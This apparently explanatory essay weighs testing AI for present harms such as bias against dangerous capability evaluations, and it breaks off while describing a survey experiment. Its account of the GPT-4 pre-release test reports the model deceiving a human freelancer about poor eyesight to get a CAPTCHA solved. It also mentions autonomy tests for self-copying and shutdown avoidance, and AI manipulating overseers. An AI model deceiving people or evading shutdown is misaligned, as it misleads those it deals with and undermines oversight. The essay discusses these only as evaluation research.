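# The case for testing AI for present harms before catastrophic capabilities

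## The tests, the harms and the two research communities

Before releasing an advanced AI model, the largest developers test whether it could break into computer networks, act for long periods without human control or help someone make a biological weapon. Some governments run such tests too. Many researchers who study discrimination, surveillance and other present harms from AI think measuring those harms should come first, because people are already suffering from them. Some add that talk of catastrophe benefits the companies selling AI. Researchers who work on severe future risks mostly answer that both kinds of test are needed, and that nobody has shown that one comes at the expense of the other. The dispute took its current form between 2020 and 2023 and was still active in late 2026.

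A *present harm* is damage that AI systems in use already do to identifiable people, such as when a hiring program marks down women, an image generator produces a fake nude of a schoolgirl, or software wrongly puts someone's name on a list of military targets. A *catastrophic capability* is an ability of a model that could contribute to mass death or very large damage. The two require different kinds of evidence. People can, at least in principle, count harms after they happen, but they have to test for capabilities, ideally before anyone uses them.

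### What the tests measure

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model has a catastrophic capability. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gave the standard statement of the idea and proposed building such tests into every stage of a model's development. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres. They defined "extreme" as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or political disruption as bad as a war between states. They listed nine capabilities to look for, including deception and political strategy. Tests for capabilities in weapons, hacking and autonomy have since become the core of the practice.

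For biology, a tester might recruit people with no laboratory training, give half of them the model and the other half only a search engine, and see which group gets further with a harmless task that a weapon-maker would also have to master. The gap between the groups is the model's *uplift*, which means how much better people do a dangerous task with the model than with the tools they already have. A cheaper and much more common test asks the model hard questions about laboratory work. For hacking, the tester puts the model on a practice network with a deliberate flaw and checks whether the model finds the flaw and uses it to read a secret file.

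The best-known autonomy test took place in the months before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. An outside group, the Alignment Research Center, checked whether the model could acquire money and computing power, copy itself and avoid shutdown, and found that it could not. But when the model needed to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, it got a human freelancer to do it by claiming to have poor eyesight. The mathematician Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, counts this as an early sign of skill at deception, though an isolated and fairly harmless one.

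Shevlane and colleagues gave a rule for reading the results: treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, *assuming* that someone misuses it or that it pursues bad goals of its own. The rule deliberately sets aside how likely the misuse is. That makes sense for a precaution, but it also means that a worrying score is compatible with nobody ever getting hurt, and a good deal of the later quarrel comes down to how much weight such a score deserves. (The same authors wanted separate "alignment evaluations" of whether a model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully.)

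A test result matters only if somebody acts on it. In the scheme of Shevlane and colleagues, a bad result during training could lead the developer to pause, change the training method or settle for a weaker model. Before release, it could lead the developer to withhold the model, add guardrails or let in a few users at a time. Later in 2023, developers began to publish policies of this kind, called *safety frameworks*, which tie test results to safeguards or release decisions, usually in an if-then form. For example, if a model can seriously help a novice towards making a biological weapon, the developer must block such requests and protect the model against theft before releasing it. OpenAI's first framework had four categories of capability, one of which was persuasion, as Häggström mentions. The developer then reports its results in a *system card*, a document it publishes with the model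 to describe its tests and limits.

The company has a lot of discretion because it writes the thresholds and runs most of the tests. Shevlane and colleagues also wanted independent auditors, but conceded that there were too few.

A social impact evaluation measures a model's bias, unequal performance, privacy leaks, environmental impact or similar effects. The classic example is a 2018 study by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They ran photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries through three companies' software for guessing a person's sex. The worst product got about 35% of the darker-skinned women wrong, while none got more than 1% of the lighter-skinned men wrong. A single accuracy figure for everyone would have hidden this gap, which is why such tests break results down by group.

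These tests are the older of the two kinds. In 2023 Shevlane and colleagues assumed that developers could already measure gender and racial bias or toxic language, and they proposed adding tests for extreme risks, since very few existed. They excluded "structural" risks, which depend heavily on the society around the system, so that testing the model alone reveals less about them. They also excluded the risk of a model doing an important job badly, which they thought existing accuracy tests would cover. Both exclusions are reasonable for a paper about extreme risks, but much of what the critics care about falls into one or the other. For example, software that wrongly accuses welfare claimants of fraud needs no dangerous capability to do harm, because the harm comes from its mistakes and from the lack of anyone in the office checking them.

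### How the dispute arose

In 2020 Gebru was co-leading Google's ethical AI team. She wrote a paper with the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington and others on the large language models that Google and its rivals were racing to build. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* whether these models had become too big. The title is a jibe at systems that string words together by probability without understanding what they mean.

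They worried about discrimination, abuse and pollution caused by systems they considered much less capable than advertised, and about who would bear these harms. They cited an estimate that one elaborate training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. (David Patterson and colleagues at Google later calculated that this estimate was nearly 90 times too high.) They argued that text scraped from the internet over-represents racist and misogynistic views, and that models trained on it amplify those views. They also warned against hype, because people readily see understanding in fluent text, even when it comes from a machine that has none. They wanted carefully chosen and documented training data instead of ever larger models.

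Senior managers at Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove her name and those of her Google colleagues. She left in December 2020. Google says she resigned, but she says Google fired her. According to Wired, Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper was subpar and that its authors had not followed the approval process, while Gebru blamed racism, sexism and censorship. When the paper came out in March 2021, it listed Margaret Mitchell, who had also overseen ethical AI research at Google, as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", with the affiliation "The Aether". Gebru and many of her colleagues in the field concluded that companies would not regulate themselves without outside pressure, which partly explains why they were so suspicious when companies later began to warn about their own products.

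The open quarrel started two years later, on 22 March 2023, a week after the release of GPT-4, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and Elon Musk was among the first to sign. It asked whether humanity should risk "loss of control of our civilization", but it also asked about propaganda and lost jobs. It demanded auditing, watermarks and liability for harm that AI causes, which most of the critics would have welcomed. The first footnote stung them because it cited *Stochastic Parrots*, which had denied that language models understand anything, to support the statement that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks.

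Mitchell and Bender objected to the letter within days. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She thought the letter treated questionable ideas as given and presented a narrative that benefited the institute's supporters. Bender was glad to see the question about propaganda but called the ones after it "unhinged" and thought those questions helped developers sell their AI systems. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that both short-term and long-term risks deserve to be taken seriously, and that citing a paper did not imply that its authors endorsed the letter.

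Tegmark's reply did not settle much, and the text of the next statement did not mention present harms. Published on 30 May in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), it was a single sentence that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. A short preamble acknowledged a broad range of "important and urgent risks", as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Some of the people warning of extinction were now also building the technology, which gave critics a new reason to question their motives.

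In November Britain hosted political leaders and technology executives at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and around the same time it founded a public institute to test advanced models. Two days before the summit, more than 100 civil society organisations called it a missed opportunity in an open letter. Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) announced the letter, which the group had coordinated with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation. The signatories complained that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities that AI affects most. In a passage quoted by UNI Global Union, they called it "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks' of 'frontier' AI systems", and they said the corporations building those systems were now trying to shape the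 rules.

### Who is on each side

The usual labels are "AI ethics" and "AI safety". Ethics researchers study mainly present harms, and safety researchers mainly severe future risks, above all the risk of losing control over very capable AI. Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, calls the difference one of emphasis. The labels are loose, many people do both kinds of work, and some people object to each name. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, point out that a biased policing tool is a safety issue for the person it flags, and that concern for future generations is itself an ethical position. They also object to "near-term" and "long-term", because discrimination will last for decades and serious trouble controlling AI might arrive within ten years.

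Bristow and colleagues see two real disagreements behind the stereotypes. The first is about how likely it is that somebody will build machines that people cannot control. Safety researchers generally expect that this will eventually be possible if development continues, while ethics researchers generally put the chance of it in the foreseeable future near zero. The second is about whose interests should come first. Safety researchers tend to count everyone's interests equally, including those of people not yet born, while ethics researchers give priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Resolving the first disagreement would not necessarily resolve the second. The two groups also agree that technology companies don't take their responsibilities seriously enough, and they support many of the same laws.

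The hostility is somewhat one-sided. Häggström expected each camp to tell the other to be quiet, but found that such calls come overwhelmingly from the ethics side. He is not a neutral observer, and it is easier for safety researchers to be gracious when presidents and prime ministers already listen to them. Bristow and colleagues also record complaints that safety researchers have belittled work on bias as "pet issues".

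A few critics recur in this debate. Gebru now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a group of academics, activists and engineers that she founded after leaving Google; Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) introduces her work there on bias and inequality. Bender has continued to attack what she regards as hype about language models. Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, co-founded the AI Now Institute, a policy research group that concentrates on the power of technology companies. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has been AI Now's chief AI scientist, argues that the preoccupation with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons distracts from the ways armies already use AI to choose targets. The two camps still overlap, since Shevlane and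 colleagues cite Khlaaf's work on risk assessment in their proposal.

These critics disagree about catastrophe. Whittaker has called existential risk from AI a "ghost story", in a remark that Häggström quotes, but another of her arguments would hold even if the risk were real. In an interview reproduced in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she objects to waiting for a threat that also reaches the most privileged person in the world, because this implies that threats to everyone else do not matter until then. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work the pause letter also cited and who also complained about it, takes existential threats seriously. She told Reuters that AI need not reach human-level intelligence to make nuclear war or climate change more dangerous. A safety researcher who proves that an AI catastrophe is possible therefore answers only the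 critics who think it close to impossible. Others accept that it is possible but think it is given too much weight, or expect it to come from ordinary systems used carelessly.

### The diversion claim and the interest claim

The *diversion claim* is that work on catastrophic capabilities takes attention or resources away from present harms. Bristow and colleagues describe a strong version, in which talk of existential risk "hijacks" the conversation and distracts regulators, academics and funders. Lennard's *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (September 2026) makes the same complaint, arguing that public debate is limited to apocalypse or redemption and so neglects data centres and AI weapons.

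The claim that AI safety diverts resources from work on present harms is about cause and effect, so unequal funding isn't enough to establish it. Suppose that safety research gets ten times as much money as research on bias. If the money comes from donors who would never have funded research on bias, safety has diverted nothing, however unfair the ratio looks. The claim could also be true of one resource and false of another. A two-day summit has a fixed number of hours and a regulator has a fixed number of staff, at least this year. But newspapers can print more about AI, and interest in one danger might even increase interest in the others.

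The *interest claim* is that talk of hypothetical catastrophe benefits AI companies. Gebru gave a recent version in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She said company leaders market faulty systems as "superintelligent" and lobby to police themselves, in order to escape liability under existing laws. Goodman (2026) reported in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* that two days earlier several of those leaders had joined President Trump at the White House to sign voluntary safety standards. Gebru's charge includes at least two claims that need different evidence. One is that frightening descriptions help sell the product, and the other is that they lead to rules the companies prefer.

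Neither part requires anyone to be lying. A company can profit from a warning that its staff sincerely believe, and the warning can also be correct. Some critics go further and say that companies raise the alarm *in order to* distract, which Häggström dismisses as conspiracy theory. That claim about motive is much harder to prove than one about benefit. Whether the warnings benefit the companies is also a separate question from whether they divert attention from present harms. Warnings of catastrophe might bring the companies strict laws that they hate and still draw attention away from discrimination, or they might make the companies rich without reducing funding for research on discrimination.

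## The arguments for putting present harms first, and the replies

Even if work on catastrophe has so far taken nothing away from work on present harms, anyone with a testing budget still has to decide what to test first. Critics give three main reasons for starting with present harms: resources are limited, present harms are easier to measure, and the people who suffer them are already badly off. Critics rarely spell out every step of these arguments, so the numbered versions are reconstructions, and a critic named alongside one may accept only some of its premises.

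### Limited attention, staff and money

1. The attention, staff and money available for dealing with AI's dangers are limited.
2. Some of what goes into catastrophic capabilities would otherwise go into present harms.
3. It would do more good there, because those harms are certain and already under way.
4. So testers, funders and regulators should deal with present harms first.

Four AI researchers, one of them a vice president at Google, gave a full version of this argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, their response to the 2023 statement on extinction. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and their colleagues point out that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many dangers at once, and funders have to choose. They think public attention is scarce too, because people take cues from each other about what to worry about and a whole debate can swing towards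 one subject. They don't want research on existential risk to stop, but they reject making the risk a *global priority* on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. They compare it to the risk of a large asteroid hitting the Earth, which has happened before and could happen again, but on which people spend relatively little because a strike is improbable.

People who put present harms first also think that rules written for one danger can get in the way of dealing with another. For example, restricting the release of open models and training data makes sense to someone who fears an AI escaping human control, but it could also make models harder to inspect and monopolies harder to prevent.

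In *AI and the falling sky*, the bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) also argue that the threat of extinction gets too much weight because it grabs headlines. They think it crowds out attention to biased algorithms, misinformation, loss of privacy, the displacement of creative work, and false statements that models present as fact. Some of their examples are fairly minor, such as a US court fining a lawyer $5,000 for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented. A more serious example is a preliminary study in which GPT-4 recommended different diagnoses and treatments depending on the patient's race or gender.

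To support the second premise, Jecker and colleagues cite the philosopher William MacAskill, a leading advocate of longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. MacAskill accepts that longtermism favours moving resources away from present concerns such as global poverty. His concession is decent evidence of what longtermism recommends, but much weaker evidence that any particular donor moved money away from research on biased software.

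People were still making the argument in late 2026. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, interviewed in Mills's *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (2026), thinks "obviously we should worry about the apocalypse". But he has a thousand other worries he considers certain to come true, starting with jobs. He wants governments to encourage companies to use AI to help workers rather than replace them. He says that if all the panic is about AI killing everyone, nobody will be able to talk about anything else.

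The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is harsher. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) responds to Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic who had warned on television that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus guesses that people who warn of extinction have raised close to a billion dollars, perhaps more, and objects that none of the work they sponsored has produced a demonstrated solution to the core problem. He also makes the interest claim, since he believes their warnings have made the AI companies richer. Even if his rough guess about the money is right, the sum doesn't by itself establish the second premise.

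Safety researchers mostly dispute that premise. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) considered four effects that critics attribute to talk of extinction: more hype and investment, executives dominating policy debates, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians legislating for the future. They asked whether each effect was happening, whether the talk had caused it, and whether it would hurt work on present harms. Funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Politicians had not clearly turned to legislating for the future either. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models but signed several on deepfakes and other current problems.

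Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they grant that some trade-offs are real. Cleaning bias and toxic language out of training data, for example, might be a priority for someone worried about present harms and useless to someone worried about losing control. (One of the authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.)

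Their reply works better against some versions of the argument than others. They reconstructed the argument from newspapers and blogs, where critics talk mostly about hype and lobbying. Nearly all of their objections fail to refute the simpler point that a legislature has only so many days. Newsom's veto stopped the catastrophe bill, but it doesn't rule out that the time California's legislators spent on the bill left them less for other work.

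A more general reply comes from *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten that borrows a distinction from economics. Two worries are *substitutes* if more of one means less of the other, and *complements* if they grow together. Sport takes up an enormous amount of attention, yet hardly anyone tells sports fans to give it up and worry about climate change, because most people can see that this would persuade nobody. Whether two worries about AI behave like substitutes is an empirical question, and researchers have tested it in experiments with members of the public.

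There is a good practical case that testing for present harms and testing for catastrophic capabilities support each other. An auditor measuring a model's bias and an auditor measuring its help with pathogens both need access from the developer and honest records of how the model behaves in use. Both would also like a promise that the company won't sue them. A law that made developers liable for the damage their models cause would give them a reason to pay for both kinds of audit. If safety researchers win access to models for outsiders, ethics researchers can use it too, provided that the terms cover their work.

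But the two kinds of testing can also compete for the resources they share. Good auditors are scarce, and one who spends a month on pathogens can't spend that month on bias. The two kinds of testing complement each other only when demand for one leads to more auditors or better access for the other. They could well compete within a single year's budget and help each other over five years, in which case the critics and their opponents would both be right about the period they have in mind.

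Watching what happens when one budget changes can show whether the second premise is true. If a developer hires a biology team and shrinks its fairness team in the same budget round, the premise is probably true of that developer. If a government cuts its tests for catastrophic capabilities and spends the money on road repairs, those tests were not taking money from research on bias.

Richards and colleagues reject the fear of a superintelligent AI that turns on humanity, but they accept that misuse of ordinary AI could cause mass death. Dangerous capability evaluations can test for the ability to assist such misuse, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon. Richards and colleagues also argue that society can safely wait, because humanity would pass several "checkpoints" on the way to extinction by AI, such as a fully automated economy, and could intervene at any of them.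 But someone has to notice when a checkpoint has been reached, and these evaluations are one way to do that. Swoboda and colleagues add that the later checkpoints are unreliable because a superintelligent system might manipulate people into not intervening, in which case the checking has to start early.

### What can be counted

1. Testing is worth most where the results reliably show who is being harmed and whether a remedy works.
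2. Researchers can count present harms.
3. Nobody can count catastrophes that have not happened, or work out their odds from past cases.
4. So testing should start with present harms.

Jecker and colleagues support the third premise by citing Eliezer Yudkowsky, although he is among the most pessimistic writers on AI. He wrote that nobody can look up the annual odds of an AI catastrophe in actuarial statistics, the way they can for asteroid strikes. According to Bristow and colleagues, ethics researchers have long complained that safety researchers assign probabilities to catastrophe without evidence. Richards and colleagues add that the further ahead anyone forecasts, the more unknowns there are, until planning around the forecast becomes impractical.

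Present harms can be simple to count. Suppose that 200 men and 200 women apply for jobs, and a company's hiring model selects 60 of the men and 42 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, so the women's rate divided by the men's is 0.70. Under US federal guidelines, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, is a warning sign of discrimination. The company would have needed to select 48 women to reach that threshold, six more than it did. If the model treated men and women alike, a gap this large would turn up by chance roughly one time in twenty. Anyone with the records can do this calculation in a minute, and can repeat it after the company changes the model to see whether the change helped.

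The ratio does not prove that the company broke the law. An employer can defend a selection method by showing that it picks people who can do the job. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, writes that US civil rights law applies this test to any screening device, including software that scores résumés. She used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law.

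Even this simple number has become a political matter. The law on *disparate impact* covers practices that look neutral but shut out one group more than another. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the US government, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of that law. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination. By October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to scrap them for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the agency was aiming for a final rule in November and an effective date in January 2027. Employers would still be liable for disparate impact, because that liability doesn't come from the guidelines, as the law firm Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026)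 points out. But the agency would no longer have its own published standard, and researchers could count the rejected women without any agreement on how many is too many.

A deeper difficulty is that reasonable measures of fairness conflict. In another invented example, a hiring model assesses two groups of 100 applicants, with 50 suitable applicants in group A and 20 in group B. In both groups, it selects 80% of the suitable applicants and, by mistake, 20% of the unsuitable ones. This is equal treatment as measured by error rates, but 80% of the applicants selected from group A are suitable, compared with only 50% of those selected from group B.

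In group A the model selects 40 suitable people and 10 unsuitable ones, so a positive result is right 80% of the time. In group B it selects 16 suitable people and 16 unsuitable ones, so a positive result is right only half the time. The general formula, where *b* is the share of suitable people in the group (the *base rate*), *t* is the share of suitable people selected and *f* is the share of unsuitable people selected, is

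share of positive results that are right = *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups but *b* differs, the answer must differ too, unless the model never selects an unsuitable person. An employer who noticed this might start to distrust everyone the model selected from group B, including the 16 who deserved the job.

Suppose the company tries to fix this by making positive results equally reliable. If the model still selects 16 suitable people from group B, it can now let through only 4 unsuitable ones. It therefore has to pass 5% of unsuitable applicants from group B while continuing to pass 20% of those from group A, which is no longer equal treatment. It also moves further from the four-fifths guideline. The original model selected 50 people from group A and 32 from group B, a ratio of 0.64. The corrected one selects 50 and 20, a ratio of 0.40. Each of these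 numbers is easy to calculate, and calculating them does not tell the company which one matters. (The base rates may be unfair themselves, if people in group B never got the chance to train for the job.)

So the second premise is true of the numbers, but deciding which numbers amount to harm takes a moral judgement. That is a smaller problem than having no numbers at all, and critics can fairly say they would prefer it.

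The main reply to the measurability argument is that ease of measurement is a poor guide to importance. Face analysis software was misclassifying darker-skinned women before anyone measured its bias. Some present harms are very hard to count, such as what people stop saying when they think they are being watched, and few ethics researchers would give those the lowest priority for that reason. The blog post *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* makes a related point, accusing the economist Daron Acemoglu of reasoning that because AI is dangerous now, it can't be dangerous later. A long, well-documented list of present harms is no evidence either way about the size of future ones.

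The third premise also confuses what a model can do with how likely anyone is to use that ability to kill large numbers of people. Dangerous capability evaluations deliberately separate the two. Testers can measure the ability with varying accuracy, though scientists dispute how much the results show about real weapons. Nobody has statistics on the likelihood. The measurability argument is therefore a strong objection to confident forecasts of catastrophe but a weaker one to the tests.

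Measuring what a model can do is hard. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) distinguishes performance, how well a system did on a particular test, from capability, the underlying ability that a tester has to infer. A score of 80% is little evidence of capability unless the tester knows how difficult the questions were. A test that works well on one kind of subject can also fail on another. For example, a dog would score zero on a written intelligence test, though dogs have some intelligence. A test of laboratory knowledge designed for students might similarly mislead when given to a language model, possibly by making the model look more useful to a weapon-maker than it would be.

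Burden thinks weak tests can give people false confidence that a system is free of bias, much as they can for deceptive behaviour. A hiring model could pass a fairness test on last year's applicants and fail on this year's. So although present harms are easier to measure than catastrophic capabilities, the difference is smaller than it first looks. It is largest when the harm is a yes-or-no decision about a person whose details are on file, so the argument from measurability best supports testing for those harms first.

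Jecker and colleagues still recommend acting on dangers whose odds are unknown. Their method is hazard analysis, which treats risk as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Reducing any of the three reduces the risk, whatever its size. A good safety culture lowers the hazard, building safety into a system early lowers exposure, and preparing for crises lowers vulnerability. Most safety researchers would agree with all of this, and would probably add that testing a model before release is part of a good safety culture.

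### Who suffers and who decides

1. People who already carry the heaviest burdens have the first claim on help.
2. Present harms from AI fall mostly on such people.
3. They had little say in the decision to test for catastrophes.
4. So testing should start with the harms they suffer, and they should have a say in what comes next.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe critics' fear of "deferred justice", in which equality has to wait until somebody has dealt with a speculative future risk. Because that risk may never go away, equality could be put off indefinitely. Unlike the other two arguments, this one would still apply if money were plentiful and every danger were easy to measure.

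Jecker and colleagues support the second premise with cases from medicine, policing, hiring and student loans. They also describe the less obvious harm of being absent from the data. According to the World Economic Forum in 2018, an average US household could generate a data point every six seconds, while the average household in Mozambique, where about 90% of people had no internet access, generated none. Developers who train and check their systems on existing data will tend to build them around the US household's needs.

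For the third premise, they cite a 2019 review of 84 documents that set out ethical principles for AI. The United States and Britain together produced more than a third of the principles, and African and South American countries were not represented. They also think the people who speak for longtermism are too alike to claim the viewpoint of all humanity, and that a narrow group is likely to miss things others would see. Whittaker makes the same complaint more bluntly when objecting to waiting for a threat that also reaches the privileged.

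Safety researchers can reply that a catastrophe would also hit disadvantaged people hardest. A pandemic spreads fastest where people live in crowded housing and can't afford to stay at home, and it kills more of them where hospitals are scarce. When Covid-19 vaccines arrived, rich countries bought most of the early supply. An attack that shut down a power grid would be worse for someone on a ventilator at home than for someone with a generator and a second house. If the worst-off have the first claim on help, that claim includes protection from engineered pandemics as well as from biased software.

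This seems right, but only if the catastrophe is reasonably likely, which many critics deny. It also doesn't address the third premise. The main victims of a danger can still resent somebody in San Francisco deciding for them that it comes first. The obvious remedy is to give them seats on the bodies that set testing priorities. Nobody knows what they would choose, and they might well keep some of the tests for biological weapons.

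Jecker and colleagues also argue that if AI wiped out humanity, the future people who would otherwise have lived would not be wronged, because they would never exist. Philosophers disagree about this, but even if it is correct, it does not apply to people alive at the time. Most of the scenarios that motivate dangerous capability evaluations, such as an engineered pandemic, involve killing people who already exist or soon will.

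Jecker and colleagues also draw on African moral traditions, in which it can be wrong to sacrifice one member of a community to help many others, and some partiality towards people living now is acceptable. On their account, past, present and future generations are one family in these traditions. That seems to be a reason to take some care over the long-term future, and they suggest that solidarity among people living now might strengthen solidarity with those who come later.

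### Multiplying lives by odds

Behind many replies to all three arguments is a calculation of *expected value*, which multiplies how good or bad an outcome would be by its probability. Suppose, with numbers invented for the purpose, that a funder can afford one of two testing programmes. The first finds bias in hospital software and saves 50 lives. The second looks for catastrophic capabilities, and cuts by 1% the chance of an event that would kill a million people. The 1% is a proportion of the chance, so a 10% chance would become 9.9%. If *p* is the chance of the event without the tests, the second programme saves on average

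*p* × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000*p* lives.

This equals 50 when *p* is 0.5%. If *p* is 5%, the second programme saves 500 lives on average, ten times as many as the hospital programme. If *p* is 0.01%, it saves one. The funder's decision depends on *p*, which nobody has measured, and on the 1%, which is just as much of a guess. If the tests cut the chance by only 0.1%, the event would have to be 5% likely for them to match the hospital programme.

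Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe vary enormously. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Marcus quoted him as evidence that people at the company sincerely believe such things, but in the same article he told readers not to worry about it happening by 2030. Swoboda and colleagues observe that leading experts disagree so widely about AI risk that at least one set of them must be fundamentally wrong.

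Critics object to using guesses like these in a calculation. Richards and colleagues compare the practice to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad, however unlikely it is. Any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite harm gives infinity, so the most extreme danger always takes priority. The calculation only appears precise, because the assumed size of the disaster already determines the result.

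The objection doesn't fully apply to the example, because a million deaths is a finite number and the hospital programme wins whenever *p* is below 0.5%. The objection gets much stronger if the funder also counts everyone who might live in the future. With a trillion future people in place of the million, again an invented figure, tests that cut the chance of extinction by 1% beat the hospital programme unless that chance is below one in 200 million. No evidence could show that the chance is that low, so the hospital programme could never win. Many people, including some who are worried about AI, take this as a sign that the method is flawed.

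A funder who refuses to do the sum still has to choose between the programmes. Without a basis for estimating the chance, the funder cannot assume it is 0.01% any more than 5%, and choosing the hospital programme in order to save the most lives means acting as though it were below 0.5%. The asteroid comparison is weak here because astronomers can estimate how rare large impacts are from a record of past ones, which is a good reason to give them low priority, but AI has no such record. A sensible funder could consider a range of probabilities and ask which decisions hold up across most of it, or could spend some money on both programmes. There is also a case for running a few cheap capability tests first, because their results might narrow the range. For example, finding that a model is useless to a would-be weapon-maker would weaken the case for spending more on that danger.

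A critic who gives priority to the worst-off could accept every number in the example and still choose the hospital programme, arguing that an institution is already wronging the 50 people, whom it owes better. No evidence about *p* would settle that disagreement, because expected value measures how many lives are lost but not who is responsible for losing them.

### Proposals for joint work

Several of the critics ask for both kinds of work. Jecker and colleagues recommend a "wide-angle lens" that takes the risk of extinction seriously alongside other problems. Richards and colleagues regret that researchers have split into camps. They criticise people in AI ethics for dismissing progress in AI and people in AI safety for raising the alarm. Roytburg and Miller found that the few links between the two fields depend on a small number of people, and they propose shared research programmes and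 venues.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives the most concrete list of openings for joint work between AI ethics and AI safety researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used language models to sort thousands of papers from both fields, looked closely at the few that engage with the other field, and found five openings. The largest is to agree on what a test result can establish. Researchers in both fields complain that tests do not measure what they are supposed to. Ethics researchers criticize benchmarks that never define what they are testing for, and safety researchers criticize probes meant to detect whether a model is being truthful, which may be picking up something as trivial as the word "not". A common standard of evidence would especially help with the measurability argument, since each side could hold the other to it.

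Their second proposal is to study how safeguards interfere with one another. Earlier researchers found that methods for reducing toxic language in models can bias those models against marginalised groups. Similarly, a filter that blocks dangerous questions about biological weapons might also block legitimate scientists, and might do so more often when they write in poor English or work at a university the filter doesn't recognise. A single experiment could show a safety team how many dangerous requests get through and an ethics team whom the filter wrongly blocks, provided it broke the results down by group.

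Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh make three other proposals. The first is joint technical research on open models, where worries about misuse conflict with worries about a few companies controlling access. The second is more work on what happens when many AI systems interact, since models built from the same components may all fail in the same way. They found only six papers connecting safety and ethics research on this topic. The third is public oversight with real powers, including audit standards that the audited companies do not write themselves. Among papers that try to bridge the two fields, 13 of the 38 from safety researchers discuss public oversight, but only 1 of the 21 from ethics researchers does, which is odd given how much ethics researchers have written about accountability elsewhere.

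Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh limit their claims about what this could achieve. They left funding, lobbying and corporate influence out of their study, and they accept that these may be the main causes of the hostility. (Kasirzadeh is affiliated with Google DeepMind as well as Carnegie Mellon University.) They also accept that open confrontation is sometimes more useful than cooperation, for instance where a compromise would weaken the rules. A shared standard of evidence would make the two kinds of testing easier to compare, but a developer with time for only one test before a release would still have to choose between them.

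## Surveys and survey experiments on concern and priorities

If talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms, people who have just read about catastrophe should worry less about those harms than people who have not. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Theirs is the most direct test so far of the diversion claim, at least for public concern.

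### Catastrophe headlines and concern about present harms

The experiment randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about the benefits of AI, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines from real ones in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in tone.

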